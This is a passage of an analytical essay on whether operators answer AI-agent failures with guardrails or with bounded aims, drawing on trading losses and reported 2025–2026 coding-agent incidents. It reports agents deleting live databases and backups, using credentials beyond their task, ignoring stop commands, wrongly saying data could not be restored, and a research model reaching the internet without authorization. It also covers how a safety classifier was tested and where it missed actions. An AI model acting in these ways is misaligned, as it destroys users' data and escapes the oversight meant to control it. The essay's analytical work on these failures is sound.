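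Bounded aims therefore give some protection against failures nobody has imagined, because a program that pushes less hard is less likely to reach any extreme, including those that no guardrail covers. But somebody has to specify a bounded aim too, and can get it wrong, as Knight did with Power Peg's counter. A quantilizer that learns from traders who regularly sell crash insurance will also sell it regularly. The $500 million example is therefore wrong to assume that a bounded design never fails. The argument for bounded aims still holds, because a guarded maximizer needs correct code just as much.

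Firms add guardrails first for two practical reasons. The firm keeps most of the extra profit, $1.8 million of the $2 million in the example, and outsiders can check the controls. An inspector can read that the cap is $200,000 and send a test order to see whether it works. It's much harder to verify the aim of a complicated trading program, especially if its developers trained it on data instead of writing its rules by hand.

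An inspector can confirm that each limit works without knowing whether the list of limits is complete. Infinium's limit on order size worked as intended, but its program accidentally got past it with thousands of one-contract orders. A maximizer that earned more by splitting its orders would do this on purpose, or at least settle on it by trial and error. A limit that rarely fails against random mistakes may therefore fail much more often against a program that gains by getting around it.

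A firm can also put a bounded design inside guardrails. In the example, this costs the firm $1.8 million a year compared with a guarded maximizer whose guardrail always works, and it pays off only if the maximizer's guardrail fails more than 37.5% of the time. The cost is easier to justify when there are many possible dangers. A trading program can affect the world only by sending orders, so a few limits on price, size, speed and total position cover most of what it can do. An agent that can also send e-mail, move money and change other programs has many more ways to cause a loss that nobody anticipated.

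## How AI developers and users responded to agent failures in 2025 and 2026

Coding agents, which are language models that write software, run commands and often have the passwords to live systems, already have this wider freedom. Between July 2025 and September 2026, four of them reportedly destroyed data or interrupted a service, and users, vendors or the press described the incidents in some detail. These cases test the fourth premise, that operators replace an agent's aim instead of adding a guardrail, more directly than trading failures can, because software vendors tend to announce their repairs while trading firms keep their strategies secret.

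### Four losses

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin spent nine days using an agent from the coding platform Replit to build an app for SaaStr, his community for business software companies. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, and had repeated his warnings eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the production database, which held the live data. According to SaaStr, it contained 1,206 records on executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then wrongly told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, and that he recovered it himself.

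Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025). Within 72 hours he announced separate databases for testing and live use, a better way to restore earlier versions, and a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans. Until then one database had served both purposes, so only Lemkin's instructions protected the live data. Replit's current documentation says that the agent can't modify the live database. The agent can still delete a table from the test database, and publishing the app applies that deletion to the live one, but Replit first flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

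The second loss happened in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. According to the Japanese trade publication @IT, engineers were using Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to fix a minor bug in Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* cites a Financial Times report, based on four unnamed people, that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, which led to a 13-hour outage. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the tools reportedly had an operator's permissions and that AWS did not require a second person to review their changes.

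Amazon publicly disputed the story. It blamed misconfigured access controls, which it called "user error", and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second outage "entirely false". It still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

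Amazon's and the newspaper's accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Somebody gave Kiro too much access. Amazon's statement doesn't describe what Kiro did with it, but if the newspaper's unnamed sources are right, the agent used that access in a way few engineers would choose for a minor bug.

On 24 April 2026, PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, suffered the most damaging of the four losses. According to its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token (a password for programs) that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know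 that it also allowed deletions. In nine seconds the agent deleted the company's live data, along with the backups that its hosting provider, Railway, kept in the same volume.

The newest backup Crane could use was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars that the rental businesses had no record of. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

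Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that the company had recovered the data. Users could already undo a deletion made on Railway's website within 48 hours, and the company extended this to deletions made by programs. It also promised to review how users create tokens, because the easiest method had given Crane's token the widest possible access. Crane had contacted lawyers the day after the deletion, but by the time of the recovery he was working with Railway on improvements, Tom's Hardware reported.

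The fourth loss is known only from one user's Reddit post, since deleted, which TechRadar's *'I broke something'* summarizes. In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software that analysed past stock option data. It was supposed to work only on copies. Ten of eleven repair jobs went well, but in the eleventh the agent cleared out an old test folder containing 614 junctions, Windows folders that point to another location. The cleanup followed them to the live files and deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes, 48,218 of them live. It also destroyed the stored history that could have restored them. TechRadar mentions no response from Anthropic, and most commenters blamed the developer for keeping no backup on another machine.

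Only the PocketOS deletion clearly counts as a blowup, because it seriously harmed other businesses. Lemkin and Crane got their data back, Amazon describes its outage as extremely limited, and none of the four operators is known to have closed. The cases are therefore better evidence of what people change after a scare than of what happens when a loss threatens a company's survival.

### Tasks, training and obstacles

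None of these agents was told to maximize anything. Each had a limited task, such as fixing a bug, and was aggressive only in how freely it could act. But a language model's behaviour also depends on its training, in which developers reward some outputs over others. If they reward an agent only for completing tasks, training will favour removing an obstacle over stopping to ask. In three of the four losses, the agent met a problem and deleted something to get past it, which fits that pattern. The fourth looks more like a technical mistake about what the folders were. No one has shown that training rewards caused any of these deletions.

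The agents' own explanations don't help much in working out why they failed. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and Crane's listed the safety rules it had broken. A model writes these explanations afterwards, and they may not describe what produced the command. Replit's agent was also wrong about a simpler question, whether Lemkin could restore his data.

Replit and Amazon restricted access to live systems, and Railway made deletions reversible. Railway's change works like a loss cap, since an agent can still send the delete command but the damage is limited. None of the companies involved announced a change to the agents' aims, such as rewarding them for stopping at an obstacle or keeping them close to what human engineers ordinarily do, as a quantilizer would.

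Lemkin and Crane had both given their agents written limits, and these were the first safeguards to fail. Crane concluded that an agent's instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the limits have to be in the systems the agent connects to. Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, had a similar experience in February 2026 with an agent called OpenClaw. It worked as intended on a small practice inbox, but when she gave it her real one, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of e-mails and continued after she told it to stop, according to TechRadar.

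### What incident databases can count

Neither these cases nor the public incident databases show how often agents cause losses. The AI Incident Database's PocketOS report, for example, is a reprinted press article. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor with AI-generated summaries that don't represent its official views. The monitor's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) presents "at least two outages" as fact, although Amazon denies the second. Its *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", which is out of date now that Railway has recovered the data.

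Like the earlier list of trading failures, these databases leave out failures that firms kept quiet about and systems that never failed. More entries could mean more accidents, more agents or more interest from journalists.

Companies that sell protection against agents also publish incident counts, and have a reason to make the problem look large. Docker, whose software isolates programs from the rest of a computer, reviewed serious incidents from October 2024 to February 2026 and sorted them into six categories, @IT reports. In one incident, in December 2025, a user asked Claude Code to tidy up old packages and lost the contents of their home folder. Such lists are useful for finding cases to check, but they don't show how common the accidents are.

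### Replacing human approval with an automatic check

Anthropic has published more data on its guardrails than the other vendors here, although the data concern its own product. Claude Code originally asked users by default to approve every command and file change. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so approving them wasn't necessarily a mistake. But users rejected 39% of Claude's proposed plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than single commands.

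About 62% of users had also weakened this safeguard themselves, either by using a mode that skips permission requests or by telling Claude Code to stop asking permission for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off.

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code as a preview in March 2026. In this mode, an automatic classifier checks each action before it runs and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After a block, Claude looks for a safer method or prompts the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval.

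To compare the filter with people, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the filter blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the filter's rate stayed the same.

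The filter blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. Testers blocked only 6 that the filter had let through, so using both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 for the filter alone. At least in this test, requiring a person to approve each command added almost no protection beyond the filter.

The test probably flatters the filter, because the testers had nothing of their own at stake and the commands were obviously dangerous. Clearing out an old test folder, as in the loss of the 48,218 files, might have looked routine to a person and to a filter. (Anthropic had made auto mode the default on several plans the month before, but TechRadar doesn't report which mode the developer was using.)

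Other tests had mixed results. Among real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action as serious as damage to live systems that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried the filter on deliberately harmful actions, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In an independent test of an earlier version, described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the filter let through most actions beyond the agent's authority.

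### Safer commands and longer sessions

The filter is a guardrail because it blocks particular actions without changing Claude's aim. It also allows more autonomy, since Claude no longer has to wait for a person before every step. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives this as the purpose of the change, because users couldn't start a large task and walk away under the old default. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. Among business customers, auto mode users submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to code), although early adopters may have been more productive anyway.

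This is the risk compensation described in the previous section, but here the filter may improve safety enough to outweigh it. In the testers' experiment, 910 dangerous commands got past people and 116 got past the filter. An agent could attempt almost eight times as many dangerous commands before the filter let through as many as people did. If the agent does 25% more work and the danger per task stays the same, the filter still lets through 84% fewer dangerous commands than people did.

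That estimate no longer holds if users start to leave riskier work unattended, which longer sessions encourage. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, already runs research agents overnight and reviews their work in the morning. An overnight agent may make a mistake and build on it for hours before anybody looks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic also describes internal near misses that would never appear in an incident database. In one long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (small units of running software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The filter flagged the commands before they ran. If it had missed them, the loss could have been far larger than Lemkin's. The example shows how much access Anthropic was willing to give an agent once it had a filter.

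Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend this to most Claude apps. Replit also gave its agents more freedom. In November it introduced Missions, in which a group of agents works towards a goal within a budget and boundaries that the user sets (Replit, 2026). In Replit's own trial, the agents built a system for monitoring its software in two days on a budget of $3,000.

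Replit suggests a mission of winning a company's first ten paying enterprise customers, with the agents choosing which industries and buyers to approach. Because it sets a target, this goal is closer to a bounded aim than "win as many customers as possible". But an agent could still spam thousands of companies to get ten customers, so the user still depends on guardrails (the budget and the boundaries) to prevent that.

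### Pauses and a shelved release

In September 2026 an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access it wasn't supposed to have. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It then had its own agents test the restricted environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

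OpenAI had been reviewing its models' activity since July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. By October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected safeguards in use, but they had not verified the repairs.

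The changes OpenAI listed were tighter network restrictions, software repairs and better monitoring. So the pause delayed training while OpenAI built guardrails. It lasted only about 3% of a year, although stopping training on that scale is probably expensive.

Anthropic also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to its IPO prospectus (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the same document, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow development only if the whole industry does. He adds that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. That expectation would give Anthropic a strong reason to keep its delays short.

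GPT-6.1 Astra is the only case in which the reported problem was the model's own behaviour. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. If OpenAI retrains the model to stay within that scope, it would be changing its training aim, and this would be the closest of these responses to a bounded design. But shelving the model is only a withdrawal, and OpenAI could instead release a later version with stronger guardrails around it.

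| Case | Response | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | Separate live database, better restoring, planning-only mode | Guardrail |
| AWS outage | Mandatory peer review for access to live systems | Guardrail |
| PocketOS deletion | 48 hours to undo any deletion on Railway | Guardrail |
| 48,218 deleted files | None reported | None |
| Routine approval in Claude Code | Automatic filter in place of most requests | Guardrail that allows more autonomy |
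| OpenAI research model online | 11-day pause, then tighter restrictions and monitoring | Delay, then guardrail |
| Security concerns at Anthropic | Later start to training a new model | Delay |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned release shelved | Withdrawal |

None of these responses is known to have changed what agents are trained to aim for, which favours the guardrail answer. But developers publish little about what they reward in training, so they could have changed it without saying so. Vendors, like trading firms, also have a reason to start with guardrails, because outsiders can check a control more easily than an aim.

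### Whether customers left

Selection could favor bounded designs without any bankruptcies if failures drove customers away from aggressive agents. Replit's revenue shows no sign of such a loss of customers. In June 2025, the month before the deletion, its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $100 million. *Replit hits $3B valuation on $150 million annualized revenue* (Bort, 2025) reports that it was $150 million by September. Both figures come from the company. *Replit passes $500M/year* (Asplund, 2026) estimates that it had reached $525 million by April 2026.

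Growth this fast can hide a substantial loss of customers. If the deletion had cost Replit a tenth of its revenue, the September figure would have been about $167 million without that loss, and nobody outside the company would have noticed the difference.

Lemkin kept using Replit. He built more than ten live apps with it in 125 days, and people had used them more than 750,000 times (SaaStr, 2025). In 2026 he was running his company with three people and more than 21 AI agents (SaaStr, 2026). But his loyalty may not be typical, because he had more contact with Replit than most customers who lose data. He gave a talk there about his apps, and Replit's leaders came to his conference.

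The larger developers also kept growing. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $40 billion in August 2026, about a month after the Hugging Face attack and roughly double the level at the end of 2025. That figure comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. Demand for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had risen sharply in the preceding weeks. Cognition (2026), which makes the coding agent Devin, announced in September that its annualized revenue was $1 billion, also without outside confirmation.

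Anthropic's figures are firmer because they come from its prospectus. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. In the year to September, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000, up from more than 950 the year before. As a group, customers who were already paying a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, even counting those who had left or cut back. Spending on Claude therefore rose greatly despite the PocketOS deletion, which involved an Anthropic model.

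Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when the Hugging Face attack made the risks of agents more visible. The slowdown isn't good evidence that customers were frightened, because revenue in the second quarter was almost 15 times what it had been a year earlier (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs*, 2026), and no company can keep growing that fast for long.

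Some investors also lowered their valuation of Anthropic in October, from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week, but this came after the company disclosed financial details and during a wider fall in technology shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the prospectus cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of how autonomous AI can cause unintended harm. The public offering was still pending on 17 November, when Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so there was no stock market price yet to show how investors weighed that risk.

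Revenue is also a weak test of whether customers want bounded designs, because they can switch to one only if somebody sells it. A customer who leaves Replit for Claude Code changes supplier but may get a similar agent. A worried customer can keep the agent and give it less access, which costs the supplier little. At PocketOS, much of the harm fell on car rental businesses that had chosen neither Cursor nor Railway. Those businesses could leave PocketOS, but the companies that supplied the agent and the hosting would lose little revenue unless contracts or liability law passed the losses back to them.
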